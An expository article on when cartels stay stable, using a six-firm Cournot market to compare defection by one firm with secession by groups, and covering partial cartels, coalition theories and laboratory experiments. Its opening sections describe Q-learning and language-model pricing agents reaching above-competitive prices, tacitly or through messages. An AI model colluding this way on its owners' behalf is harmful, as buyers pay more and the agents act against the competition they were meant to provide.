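# Stability of collusion among AI agents when subgroups can secede and defect

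## What makes collusion self-enforcing, and how defection differs from secession

Competitors, or other agents meant to act independently, collude when they act in ways that benefit them jointly at the expense of others. For example, when sellers all keep their prices high, each earns more than it would under competition, and buyers pay more. Economists have long studied why some of these arrangements last and others collapse. The same question now applies to software, since programs set many prices and AI agents can bid, trade and negotiate for their owners.

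Collusion may be explicit, when the parties communicate and agree, or tacit, when each holds back because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it does not. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003) that tacit collusion need not involve any communication. Economists still call it collusion because the resulting prices may resemble those of an official cartel. A cartel is the set of firms or agents that collude, and it may include the whole market or leave some competitors outside. Antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion, so a member cannot sue a partner who cheats, and tacit collusion involves no contract to sue over. Collusion therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means it lasts only while the participants do better by keeping to it than by breaking it.

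In *On the Stability of Collusion*, d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986) found two opposing forces in the older literature. George Stigler observed that the firms in an industry earn the most in total when they act together as a monopolist. F. M. Scherer observed that a price near the monopoly level gives each member a strong reason to "chisel", or undercut the others slightly to gain extra orders at a price still above cost. The usual theory weighs these forces for one firm at a time. But members can also act in coalitions, which are sets of agents able to choose their actions jointly, and two or three members together might break an arrangement that none would break alone.

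### Defection and secession

A cartel member can defect or secede. A defector breaks the collusive terms while the others still keep them, and it benefits from their restraint only until they notice. In a secession, a member or subgroup leaves openly and then acts as a separate unit. Because the departure is open, the remaining members can revise their plans at once, and the seceder's earnings depend on how they do so.

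The oil producers' alliance offers recent cases of both. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would leave the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and the wider OPEC+ group on 1 May. It had been pumping about 3.4 million barrels a day before the war with Iran, against a capacity of roughly 5 million, and had complained for years that its quota was too low, according to the Los Angeles Times in *United Arab Emirates says it will leave OPEC* (2026), which also pointed to its worsening relations with Saudi Arabia. That is secession. The others carried on: on 3 May seven OPEC+ countries agreed to raise their combined June quota by 188,000 barrels a day, as The Astana Times reported in *UAE Exit Puts OPEC+ and Kazakhstan’s Oil Strategy to Test* (2026). Defection had been going on inside the alliance well before this. An oil analyst, Olzhas Baidildinov, told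 Qazinform, for *UAE to exit OPEC+*, that a few members had carried most of the production cuts while others failed to comply or raised their output. (The exit reveals little so far about what secession does to prices, because the war had closed the Strait of Hormuz and much of the Emirates' oil could not reach the market anyway.)

### The agents

Research on collusion among AI agents deals mostly with two kinds of program. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates it from experience. Suppose the agent is in situation s (last period's prices, say), takes action a (a new price), earns profit π and finds itself in situation s′. It then revises its estimate as follows:

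Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The rule does not refer to rivals or agreements. According to the literature review in *Institutional AI* (2026), independent Q-learners can still settle on prices above the competitive level without explicit communication, although the stability of those prices depends on the timing of moves and on what the agents can observe.

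A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of the market or task and chooses an action, sometimes after exchanging messages with other agents. It can collude explicitly, through messages, or tacitly, through its prices or quantities alone.

Neither kind of agent necessarily behaves like the firms in economic theory, which cheat whenever it is profitable. A learning program may never discover a profitable way to cheat, and it may also cheat when it would have earned more by keeping the agreement. The theory is still the natural benchmark because it gives the profit an agent must forgo to keep an agreement.

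### A market of six firms

The incentives can be calculated in a small example with six identical firms that produce the same good at zero cost. The firms choose their quantities simultaneously, which economists call Cournot competition, and the market price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is total output. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz use the same market for any number of firms n.

If the six act as one monopolist, they maximise Q(1 − Q), which gives a total output of 1/2, a price of 1/2 and a joint profit of 1/4. An equal split gives each firm a quota of 1/12 and a profit of 1/24.

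If a single firm chooses for itself while the other five together produce X, it earns q(1 − X − q) from producing q, and its best choice is q = (1 − X)/2. Under the cartel X is 5/12, so the firm's best quantity is 7/24, three and a half times its quota. The price falls to 7/24 and the defecting firm earns 49/576, about double its cartel profit. Each of the five firms that kept its quota now earns 7/288, a little over half its cartel profit.

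The cartel quotas are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. In this market's Nash equilibrium, every firm produces its best response to the others' outputs. With equal outputs, q = (1 − 5q)/2, so q = 1/7. The price is then 1/7 and each firm earns 1/49.

| Situation | Firm's output | Total output | Price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
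| Full cartel | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/24 (0.042) |
| Cournot competition | 1/7 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1/49 (0.020) |
| Cheating alone for one period | 7/24 | 17/24 | 7/24 | 49/576 (0.085) |

If the firms met only once, the cartel would fail, because any firm that expected the other five to keep their quotas would do better to exceed its own. The cartel would also fail if they met a fixed number of times. In the last period no firm has future profits to lose by cheating, so all six play Cournot. Nothing done in the period before can change that, so they play Cournot then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

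### When the future deters a lone cheat

The firms' incentives change when they meet repeatedly with no known end. Those incentives then depend on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Profit two periods ahead has weight δ², and so on, so a profit of π in every period from now on is worth π/(1 − δ) today. With an interest rate of R per period, δ equals 1/(1 + R). A chance that the market will disappear before next period lowers δ further.

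Friedman (1971), in *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames*, developed an equilibrium concept for repeated games of this kind. In the simplest strategy in that tradition, each firm produces its quota as long as everyone always has, and after any breach all firms produce the Cournot quantity forever. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, works through this strategy for the linear market. The threat is credible when firms act alone, because the Cournot quantities are a Nash equilibrium in every period, so no firm gains by being the only one to refuse to carry out the punishment. Game theorists call such a plan subgame-perfect, meaning that it is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which a firm has cheated.

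Will the threat deter a firm in the six-firm market? Cheating brings in 49/576 − 1/24 = 25/576 once. From the next period on it costs the firm 1/24 − 1/49 = 25/1176 in every period. The gain equals 49/24 of one period's loss, a little over two periods' worth. A loss that starts next period and never ends counts δ/(1 − δ) times, so the firm stays honest if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 49/24, that is, δ ≥ 49/73, or about 0.67.

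The same steps work for n firms. The cartel profit is 1/(4n), the Cournot profit is 1/(n + 1)², and a lone cheat earns (n + 1)²/(16n²). In general the threshold is the one-period gain from cheating divided by the difference between the cheat's profit and the Cournot profit. After the common factor (n − 1)²/(16n²) cancels, this leaves

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain collusion, ten firms need 0.75 and a hundred need 0.96. The threshold rises because each member's share of the cartel profit shrinks as the cartel grows, so it has less to lose by defecting. Large cartels are even harder to sustain when firms compete on price. If their goods are identical, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, and the price war that follows drives profit to zero. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for this case,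 or 0.83 for six firms.

A threshold of 0.67 is easy to meet. It corresponds to an interest rate of 49% per period, and firms that reset their output every month or every day face nothing like that. Experimenters also tend to give their agents plenty of patience: in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the benchmark pair of language-model pricing agents has a discount factor of 0.95. (The market there is a different one, so 0.67 is only a rough guide to it.)

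The calculation assumes that every firm sees every other firm's output at the end of each period. If the others take two periods to notice, the cheating firm earns its extra profit twice before the punishment begins, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ 49/73 and the threshold for δ rises to 0.82. Slow or noisy monitoring can therefore break an agreement that seemed stable.

Whether collusion holds also depends on the punishment. The MIT OpenCourseWare chapter also studies price wars in which all firms flood the market, push the price to zero for a set number of periods and then return to their quotas. In the six-firm market, a one-period war never deters cheating, however patient the firms are, because a firm gains an extra 25/576 by cheating and loses at most its cartel profit of 24/576 in the war. A two-period war deters cheating once δ reaches about 0.64.

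Firms that fall short of the threshold can still collude by making a smaller cut in output, which leaves less to gain by cheating. With δ = 0.5 and the threat of a permanent return to Cournot, the six firms can each hold output to about 0.104. The price is then 0.38 and each firm earns 0.039, about 94% of the full-cartel profit.

The condition shows when collusion could withstand cheating by a single firm, not whether firms will collude. Playing Cournot in every period is an equilibrium at any discount factor, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will reach.

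### What the lone-cheat condition leaves out

Every comparison so far changes one firm's conduct and holds the other five to the plan. This follows the standard theory of repeated games, in which only individuals choose actions, as Ali and Liu (2019) note in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*. Allowing groups to act raises three further questions about the six-firm market.

The threshold of 49/73 does not show whether several firms could profit by cheating together, because all three profits used to calculate it are those of a firm acting alone. Suppose two of the six firms raise their output while the other four keep to 1/12 each. The pair would choose quantities to maximize their joint profit, and one might pay the other for taking part.

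Whether a subgroup gains by leaving openly and continuing to act as a unit depends on what the remaining firms do next. Three firms that secede can keep colluding with one another, and the other three might form their own cartel or act independently. The departing firms would not earn the Cournot profit of 1/49 in either case.

After a breach, the plan holds every firm, innocent or guilty, to a profit of 1/49 per period, although 1/24 is still attainable. The plan passes the usual test because no single firm can restore the cartel. All six together could, however, and each would roughly double its profit by cancelling the punishment. Economists call this renegotiation. Ali and Liu distinguish it from joint cheating: a coalition that cheats takes the plan for later periods as given, whereas firms that renegotiate replace the plan itself. If every firm expects the others to forgive a breach,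 the threat of punishment may no longer deter cheating.

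## Cartels that no single firm wants to leave or join

Many cartels leave out part of their industry. According to *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms* (Gomez-Martinez, 2017), the worldwide citric acid cartel of the 1990s had five members and covered about 60% of production, and a European cartel in industrial copper tubes that lasted from 1988 to 2001 covered about 75%. Economists call such a cartel partial and the competitors outside it the fringe. The members hold back output to keep the price up, while the fringe sells at the high price without limiting its own output. A member may therefore wonder whether it would do better outside.

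The standard test comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*. When the cartel has k firms, each member earns a profit of M(k) and each firm in the fringe earns F(k).

- A cartel is internally stable if M(k) ≥ F(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving.
- A cartel is externally stable if F(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

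A stable cartel meets both conditions. A cartel of the whole industry counts as externally stable because no firm is left to join. A member considering leaving compares its profit with F(k − 1) rather than F(k), because its departure makes the cartel smaller and changes the price. The conditions concern secession, not defection, and assume that the remaining members continue as a smaller cartel when one firm leaves.

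### When the cartel sets the price

D'Aspremont and colleagues applied the test to price leadership, in which a dominant group of firms sets the price for the whole market. Their model has n identical firms whose marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, rises with output. The cartel names a price p. Each fringe firm takes that price as given and expands until its marginal cost equals p, which gives it an output of S(p). If buyers want D(p) units in total, the cartel can sell what remains:

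D(p) − (n − k) S(p)

The cartel knows how the fringe will respond, so it sets the price that maximizes its members' joint profit on the residual demand. The members split the output equally.

Outsiders always earn more than members in this model. Both sell at the same price and have the same costs, but the cartel has to restrict its members' output to support the price. An outsider could copy a member's output and earn the same profit, but it produces more because the extra units still sell for more than they cost to make. Stigler described the same difficulty with mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter would receive from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

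It seems to follow that members will keep leaving until the cartel is gone. Stigler drew roughly that conclusion, but d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that it overlooks the effect of a departure on the price. With a finite number of identical firms, some cartel size is always stable. Their proof is a search that starts with the smallest cartel:

1. Let one firm lead. It could always choose the competitive price, so it earns at least as much as it would under competition and has no reason to give up the lead.
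2. Ask whether an outsider would gain by joining. If not, the cartel is stable and the search ends.
3. If an outsider would gain, then M(2) > F(1). The same inequality means that neither firm in a cartel of two would gain by leaving, so the larger cartel is internally stable. Repeat step 2 with this cartel.

The search must end, either at a size that no outsider wants to join or at the full cartel. The method works because leaving reverses joining, so a firm that gains by joining would lose by leaving again.

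The theorem does not give the size of the stable cartel, and it even allows a "cartel" of one firm. For a specific answer we need specific costs. The six zero-cost firms of the worked example will not do here, because a price-taking firm with no costs would want to sell an unlimited amount at any positive price. D'Aspremont and colleagues instead used a market where producing q units costs q²/2 and demand is n(1 − p). In their later chapter, d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz derive the profits for this market:

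M(k) = 1 / (2(4 − (k/n)²)) and F(k) = 2 / (4 − (k/n)²)²

In an example with six firms, each earns 0.125 under competition. If three of them form a cartel, each member earns 0.1333 and each outsider earns 0.1422. A member that left would earn only 0.1322, because the price would fall, and an outsider that joined would earn only 0.1406, so no firm gains by leaving or joining. A cartel of four is not stable, because each member earns 0.1406 and could earn 0.1422 by leaving.

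Three is the only stable cartel size in this market, provided the market has at least three firms. When Reinhard Selten asked at a conference why the number did not grow with the industry, d'Aspremont replied that there was no reason to expect the same result in other markets. A three-firm cartel raises its members' profits by about 7% in an industry of six firms, but by about 0.02% in an industry of a hundred. D'Aspremont and colleagues found that no cartel is stable in an industry of infinitely many tiny firms, where a single departure has no effect on the price.

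### When all firms choose quantities at once

Suppose k firms in the six-firm Cournot market form a cartel. The cartel acts as a single seller, so the market has 7 − k independent sellers, and each earns the Cournot profit for that number, 1/(8 − k)². Each outsider keeps that whole amount, while the cartel divides it among its k members.

| Cartel size k | Price | Member's profit, 1/(k(8 − k)²) | Outsider's profit, 1/(8 − k)² | Member's profit after leaving |
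|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cartel) | 0.143 | 1/49 (0.020) | 1/49 (0.020) | – |
| 2 | 0.167 | 1/72 (0.014) | 1/36 (0.028) | 1/49 (0.020) |
| 3 | 0.200 | 1/75 (0.013) | 1/25 (0.040) | 1/36 (0.028) |
| 4 | 0.250 | 1/64 (0.016) | 1/16 (0.063) | 1/25 (0.040) |
| 5 | 0.333 | 1/45 (0.022) | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| 6 (full cartel) | 0.500 | 1/24 (0.042) | – | 1/9 (0.111) |

A firm that leaves the full cartel while the other five stay together earns 1/9 instead of 1/24, nearly three times as much. Leaving also raises a firm's profit at every other cartel size, so no cartel in this market is stable. The same holds in any market with three or more firms, and the only stable cartel is one of both firms in a two-firm market.

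Here, the search used to prove the theorem would stop at its first step. A cartel of one firm is just a Cournot competitor, and no second firm wants to join it, because each of the two would then earn 1/72 instead of 1/49.

Much of the difference from price leadership comes from how far an outsider can expand. In the price-leadership market, rising costs limit how much fringe firms produce, so a firm gains little extra by being in the fringe. With zero costs there is no such limit, and the lone outsider to a five-firm cartel sells as much as the five members combined.

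The table also shows that a cartel of two, three or four firms earns each member less than the 1/49 it would earn with no cartel. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds published this result for mergers in 1983, and the arithmetic is the same for a cartel that maximizes joint profit. When two firms collude, they cut their joint output from 2/7 to 1/6. The four outsiders respond by each expanding from 1/7 to 1/6, which replaces four-fifths of the cut. The price therefore rises only from 0.143 to 0.167, which is too little to make up for the pair's lost sales.

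In general a cartel of k firms out of n beats Cournot competition only if

k(n − k + 2)² < (n + 1)².

With six firms, a cartel needs at least five members to be profitable. With five firms, a cartel of four exactly breaks even, and no cartel with less than 80% of the firms can be profitable in this type of industry. The members of a small cartel therefore lose money by colluding, and each would also do better by leaving.

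### When the cartel moves first

A cartel has better prospects if it can commit to an output before the fringe chooses. Shaffer (1995) analysed this case, and *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry* (von Auer and Pham, 2023) presents a general version of the model. If the cartel chooses a total output X, each of the 6 − k outsiders does best by producing (1 − X)/(7 − k), which is also the price. The cartel's profit is then X(1 − X)/(7 − k), which is largest at X = 1/2 whatever the size of the cartel. At that output, each member earns 1/(4k(7 − k)) and each outsider earns 1/(4(7 − k)²).

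| Cartel size k | Price | Member's profit | Outsider's profit | Member's profit after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.042 | – | 0.063 |

Four is the only stable cartel size. A member that left a cartel of four would earn 0.016 instead of 0.021, and an outsider that joined it would earn 0.025 instead of 0.028. Members of every cartel in the table now also earn more than the Cournot profit of 0.0204, although only about 2% more in cartels of three or four.

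Leadership makes a small cartel good for buyers and bad for outsiders. With two or three members, the leading cartel produces so much that the outsiders cut their output, and the price still falls below the Cournot price of 0.143. Posada (2001), in *Leadership Cartels in Industries with Differentiated Products*, found this pattern more generally, but also found that the stable cartel is always large enough to harm buyers and other users of the market on balance. When products are close substitutes, the stable cartel has 6 firms out of 10, 12 out of 25 and 46 out of 100. When products differ widely, it has three firms in all but the largest industries.

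All of this depends on the cartel's ability to commit to its output. Once the two outsiders have settled on 1/6 each, the four members would earn more by cutting their joint output from 1/2 to 1/3. If the outsiders expect that cut, they will produce more, and the market returns to the simultaneous case, where no cartel is stable.

If the commitment is granted, however, the four-firm cartel is also hard to break by cheating. A member that secretly chooses its best output, while the others keep theirs unchanged, raises its profit for one period by only about 2%. Posada considers the mildest response, in which the others continue the cartel without the cheat. The cheat then earns 0.016 in every later period instead of 0.021. On these numbers, a member has no reason to cheat if its discount factor is at least 1/13, or about 0.08, compared with 0.67 for the full cartel under the threat of a permanent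 return to Cournot. Because members already earn more inside the four-firm cartel than outside it, the cartel hardly needs any further punishment. However, each member earns only about half of what it would in the full cartel.

Von Auer and Pham point to a way to keep every firm in the cartel. Suppose the full cartel produces slightly more than 0.6 in total instead of 0.5. Each firm then earns just under 0.04, about 96% of its share of the monopoly profit. If one firm leaves and the other five still produce 0.6, the seceder's best output is 0.2, which lowers the price to 0.2 and earns it 0.04. It gains nothing by leaving, because the cartel's higher output leaves less for an outsider to exploit. But the argument requires the five to keep their joint output at 0.6 after the departure, so each of them must expand while the price halves. This is close to a punishment, and the model assumes it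 without showing that the five would choose it.

### What people do in laboratory markets

An experiment at the University of Düsseldorf placed 84 people in four-firm Cournot markets with simultaneous choices and paid them according to their profits. In each of ten periods, the players first indicated whether they were willing to join a cartel. They then learned how many others were willing, and the willing players voted on whether to form it. If all of them voted yes, they were bound to the cartel output, and the outsiders automatically received the profit from their best response.

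Each player earned 64 points under competition and 100 in a full cartel. In a three-firm cartel, each member earned 59 and the outsider about 178. Without communication, full cartels formed 24% of the time and partial cartels 1%, and players rejected the three-firm cartel in 97% of the cases where it was on offer. The theory predicts this, since the three members would have earned less than under competition.

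In a second version, the experimenters raised the members' payment in a three-firm cartel to 70, so that accepting it was better than competing. Partial cartels then made up 13% of outcomes and full cartels 7%. Players still rejected the three-firm cartel more than half the time, and fewer of them volunteered to join, perhaps because each hoped to be the one outside. When players could chat for a minute before deciding, full cartels rose to 97% of outcomes in the first version and 73% in the second, though these figures are rough because only seven groups had the chat. Some players used the chat to warn that they would refuse any partial cartel as unfair. Models of internal and external stability leave out fairness, since they assume that a firm accepts any arrangement that pays it more than the alternative, however much more an outsider receives.

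An earlier experiment by Clemens and Rau also produced only all-inclusive cartels, although their theory predicted partial ones. Gomez-Martinez suspected that identical firms found it hard to settle who should stay out, and that the outsider's large profit discouraged the others. He therefore gave his firms unequal capacities. Three big and three small firms set prices over 15 rounds, and every five rounds each firm decided whether to join a cartel. Members could chat with one another for a fee.

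A cartel in this market can raise the price only if its members hold at least 60% of total capacity, because otherwise the outsiders can serve all the buyers. It is internally stable when any single departure would let the outsiders serve the whole market and bring the price down. Partial cartels were the usual outcome, and big firms joined more often than small ones. Cartels with enough capacity to raise the price lasted 8.9 rounds on average. When Gomez-Martinez merged a big firm with a small one, leaving five firms, the average fell to 4.8 rounds, contrary to the usual worry that mergers make collusion last longer.

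In *Collusion and Competition in Oligopolistic Markets*, Odenkirchen (2020) fixed a cartel's membership in advance to see how outsiders exploit it. His 144 subjects played in markets with two large firms, which could supply 200 units each, and two small firms, which could supply 50 each. Buyers wanted 300 units and would pay at most 100 per unit. In half the sessions, the two large firms could chat and the small ones could not. The standard prediction is that the large firms charge 100 and the small firms, as outsiders, charge slightly less and sell everything they can make, while the cartel members sell half their capacity.

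Partial cartels did form and raised prices across the market, but outsiders charged clearly less than members on average. Many members refused to keep their price at 100 while outsiders undercut them. They used the chat to agree on a lower price for the next period, took the outsiders' customers, and later raised their prices again. Without the chat, a firm that lowered its price would have looked like it was cheating and might have set off a price war. The outsiders could not predict these moves and often priced lower than they needed to. Communication therefore gives a cartel a way to limit outsiders' gains, which the models above omit because they assume one fixed price or output.

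*Partial Cartels and Ringleaders* (Bruttel, Rau and Werner, 2025), which reports the most recent experiments, compared markets that allowed partial cartels with markets that required everyone to take part. Individual players were less willing to communicate when they could free-ride on a cartel of the others, but communication took place more often overall, and prices rose when enough firms joined in. High prices still depended on cartels that included everyone. In the six-firm Cournot market, a single firm gains most by leaving a cartel of that size.

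## Why a group's gain from leaving depends on what the others do next

The tests described so far let firms leave a cartel only one at a time. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) repeats Shaked's 1986 objection that a cartel can pass such a test even though several members would all gain by leaving together.

Those tests also assume that the remaining members continue as a smaller cartel. The remaining members could instead stop colluding or split into rival groups. In the six-firm market, their choice determines whether anyone gains by leaving.

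### If the others stay together

Suppose k of the n firms leave the full cartel and form a cartel of their own, while the other n − k stay together. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz calculated the profits for this case. The market now has two sellers, and each cartel earns the Cournot profit for two sellers, 1/9. Each firm that left therefore earns 1/(9k), compared with 1/(4n) in the full cartel. It gains if

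1/(9k) > 1/(4n), that is, k < 4n/9.

The departing group earns 1/9 whatever its size, which is four-ninths of the monopoly profit of 1/4. If the full cartel shares profit equally among the firms, any group with less than four-ninths of them earns more by leaving.

With six firms, 4n/9 is about 2.7. If two firms leave together, each earns 1/18, a third more than the 1/24 it earned in the cartel. If three leave together, each earns only 1/27, which is less than its cartel profit. The price falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in both cases. When two firms leave, each of the four that remain earns 1/36, a third less than before.

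A firm that leaves alone earns the most, 1/9. If the others are sure to stay together, a firm that wants to leave prefers to do so alone, and the possibility of group departures does not make the full cartel less stable.

### If the others stop colluding

Now suppose that the departing group stays together but the other firms act independently. Each firm in the group then earns the same as a member of a partial Cournot cartel:

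1/(k(n − k + 2)²).

This never exceeds 1/(4n), so no group of any size can gain by leaving. As k grows from 1 to n, the denominator rises and then falls, so it is lowest at one end of the range. At k = n it equals 4n, and at k = 1 it equals (n + 1)², which is larger by (n − 1)².

| Firms leaving together | Each leaver's profit if the others stay together | Each leaver's profit if the others act alone |
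|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/49 (0.020) |
| 2 | 1/18 (0.056) | 1/72 (0.014) |
| 3 | 1/27 (0.037) | 1/75 (0.013) |
| 4 | 1/36 (0.028) | 1/64 (0.016) |
| 5 | 1/45 (0.022) | 1/45 (0.022) |

Each firm earns 1/24, or 0.042, by staying. Therefore, no group gains by leaving the cartel under one assumption about what the remaining firms do next, but a single firm or a pair does gain under the other.

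### The core

The cartel might try to keep its members by dividing the profit unequally. Game theorists study this using the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Let v(S) be the profit a group S would earn by leaving. A division of the monopoly profit is in the core if every possible group S receives at least v(S) in total.

In a market, v(S) depends on how the firms outside S organise themselves, so each assumption about them produces its own core. Currarini and Marini describe several versions. The delta-core assumes that the outsiders form one cartel, and the gamma-core assumes that they all act alone. (The delta here has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

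In the six-firm market, the delta-core is empty. Each firm could earn 1/9 by leaving, so the cartel would have to pay out at least 6/9 to keep all six, but it earns only 1/4. The delta-core is also empty in any market of this type with three or more firms.

The gamma-core contains the equal division and many others, some very unequal. For example, one firm could take 5/36, more than half the monopoly profit, and leave 1/45 for each of the other five. Those five would earn no more by leaving together, and any smaller group of them would earn less by leaving.

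An older approach, from von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), counts only the profit a group can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do. If costs are zero, outsiders with enough capacity could flood the market and push the price to zero. A departing group could not guarantee itself any profit, so every division of the monopoly profit would be in the core. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, object that outsiders have no reason to behave in such a "bloodthirsty fashion". In a market of two firms, for instance, each can break off negotiations and expect its Cournot profit, so it would never accept less.

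Currarini and Marini also consider a departing group that commits to its output before the remaining firms, each acting alone, choose theirs. In the six-firm market, each member of a departing group of k firms then earns 1/(4k(7 − k)). A firm that leaves alone earns exactly 1/24, and members of larger departing groups earn less. The full cartel survives only if it divides profits equally, because any firm that received less than 1/24 would leave.

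### Which reaction is credible?

The firms left behind will presumably do whatever is most profitable for them. In a market of three firms, each earns 1/12 in the full cartel. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the two earn 1/18 each. They would earn 1/16 each by competing, so their cartel breaks up. The firm that left then also earns 1/16, which is less than the 1/12 it gave up, so a firm that foresees this has no reason to leave.

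A cartel of four firms, each earning 1/16, is in a similar position. After one leaves, the remaining three would each earn 1/27 if they stayed together and 1/25 if they separated, so they separate and the leaver's profit drops to 1/25. Two firms that leave together earn at most 1/18 each, which is also less than 1/16, so neither a single firm nor a pair gains by leaving.

With six firms, however, the five left behind earn 1/45 each if they stay together and only 1/49 each if they all separate. They therefore cannot credibly threaten to dissolve, and the leaver can expect to earn 1/9.

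However, the five might split into smaller groups instead of separating completely. The leaver's profit depends only on how many sellers the market ends up with. It is 1/9 with two sellers, 1/16 with three and 1/25 with four. Since 1/25 is slightly less than the 1/24 it earns by staying, leaving raises its profit only if the other five end up in no more than two groups. To find out whether they will, we need a theory of where the splitting stops.

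### When groups can keep splitting

Ray and Vohra describe a negotiation that starts with all the players in one room. A group can leave for a room of its own, but it cannot return or join players from other rooms. Players in the same room can make a binding agreement, while different rooms compete as in a Nash equilibrium. The theory therefore covers secession but not cheating within a group.

Before leaving, a group considers where any later splits will end. An arrangement lasts if no group in it would gain by starting a chain of splits that leads to another lasting arrangement. We can find the lasting arrangements by starting with six separate firms, where no further split is possible, and working back towards the full cartel. The six firms can divide into groups in eleven ways:

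| Group sizes | Profit of each firm, by group | Does the arrangement last? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/49 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/72 in the pair, 1/36 alone | No, the pair separates |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1/50 in a pair, 1/25 alone | No, both pairs separate |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1/75 in the trio, 1/25 alone | No, the trio separates |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1/64 in the four, 1/16 alone | No, the four separate |
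| 2, 2, 2 | 1/32 | Yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/48 in the trio, 1/32 in the pair, 1/16 alone | Yes |
| 3, 3 | 1/27 | No, one firm leaves a trio |
| 4, 2 | 1/36 in the four, 1/18 in the pair | No, one firm leaves the four |
| 5, 1 | 1/45 in the five, 1/9 alone | No, a pair leaves the five |
| 6 | 1/24 | No, one firm leaves |

When one firm leaves the full cartel, two of the remaining five also leave, as a pair, and the splitting ends with a trio, a pair and a single firm. The first firm to leave therefore earns 1/16, rather than the 1/9 it would earn if the other five stayed together. Even 1/16 is 1.5 times its share of the full cartel's profit. Dividing that profit unequally would not keep the six together, because each firm would demand at least 1/16, and the total, 3/8, is more than the cartel earns.

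The five-firm cartel shows why groups need a separate test. If one member left, the other four would earn only 1/64 each if they stayed together, so they would separate, and the leaver would end up with 1/49 instead of 1/45. A member that looks ahead therefore would not leave alone. But two members that leave together gain, earning 1/32 each, because the three they leave behind earn 1/48 each and have a slight reason to stay together.

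The difference between 1/48 and 1/49 is so small that a slight cost of running a cartel could break up the trio. The full cartel would still fail, because no pair would gain by leaving the five if the trio would not last, and so the first leaver would earn 1/9.

The table also shows that two trios are stable against moves by a single firm only if the firm's one alternative is to join the other trio, where it would earn 1/36 instead of 1/27. If it can set up alone, it earns 1/16 and so gains by leaving. This qualifies a result of d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, who describe two cartels of nearly equal size as stable against single-firm moves.

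Ray and Vohra applied their theory to Cournot markets of up to nine firms. The full cartel always breaks up with five to eight firms, but it can last with four or fewer, or with nine, so adding firms does not steadily weaken it. The cartel breaks up when some smaller arrangement can last and gives a leaver more than its cartel share. If the smaller arrangements would also fall apart, the full cartel survives. Ray and Vohra call the full cartel "efficient", but this refers only to the firms' combined profit, and buyers are better off when the cartel fails.

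Under the theory, groups that split cannot reunite, even when they would earn more together. After a split into a trio, a pair and a single firm, the three groups earn 3/16 in total, but they could share 1/4 by reuniting. Real firms can try to rebuild a cartel after a split, and a leaver might then receive much more or much less than the theory allows. The theory also favors the group that leaves first, because it assumes that when several continuations are possible, the group can count on the one it prefers.

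### When groups form one at a time

Francis Bloch studied the opposite process, in which players start alone and build groups, in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996). One player proposes a group, and the proposed members answer in turn. If all accept, the group forms and can never change. If someone refuses, that player makes the next proposal. A fixed rule, such as equal shares, divides each group's profit.

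In the six-firm market, the first firm does best by staying alone. If the second firm also stayed alone, the last four would each earn 1/64 in a cartel but 1/49 competing separately, so they would not form one, and the second firm would also earn 1/49. The second firm does better by proposing a cartel of all five remaining firms, which gives each of them 1/45. The first firm then earns 1/9.

Bloch's theory therefore predicts a five-firm cartel with one outsider, while Ray and Vohra predict that the five will split again. The predictions differ because Bloch's rules commit firms to a cartel once they join, so no pair can leave it later. In both theories, the full cartel will not last, and the firm that stays out earns more than any other.

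### Firms that look several moves ahead

Michael Chwe (1994) developed a more general account of foresight that does not require splits to be permanent. A group may make itself temporarily worse off if it expects others' later moves to leave it better off. One arrangement indirectly dominates another if a chain of moves leads to it and everyone who moves prefers the end of the chain to the situation when they moved. Chwe's own test is cautious because it rejects an arrangement only if some group could leave and be better off at every stable end point that might follow.

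Effrosyni Diamantoudi (2005) applied this kind of foresight to price-leadership cartels. As Kamijo and Nakanishi (2007) explain in *Stability of Price Leadership Cartel with Endogenous Pricing*, she found an inconsistency in the standard test for single firms. In that test, a firm considering leaving foresees that the remaining cartel will change its price, but does not consider that other members might leave too.

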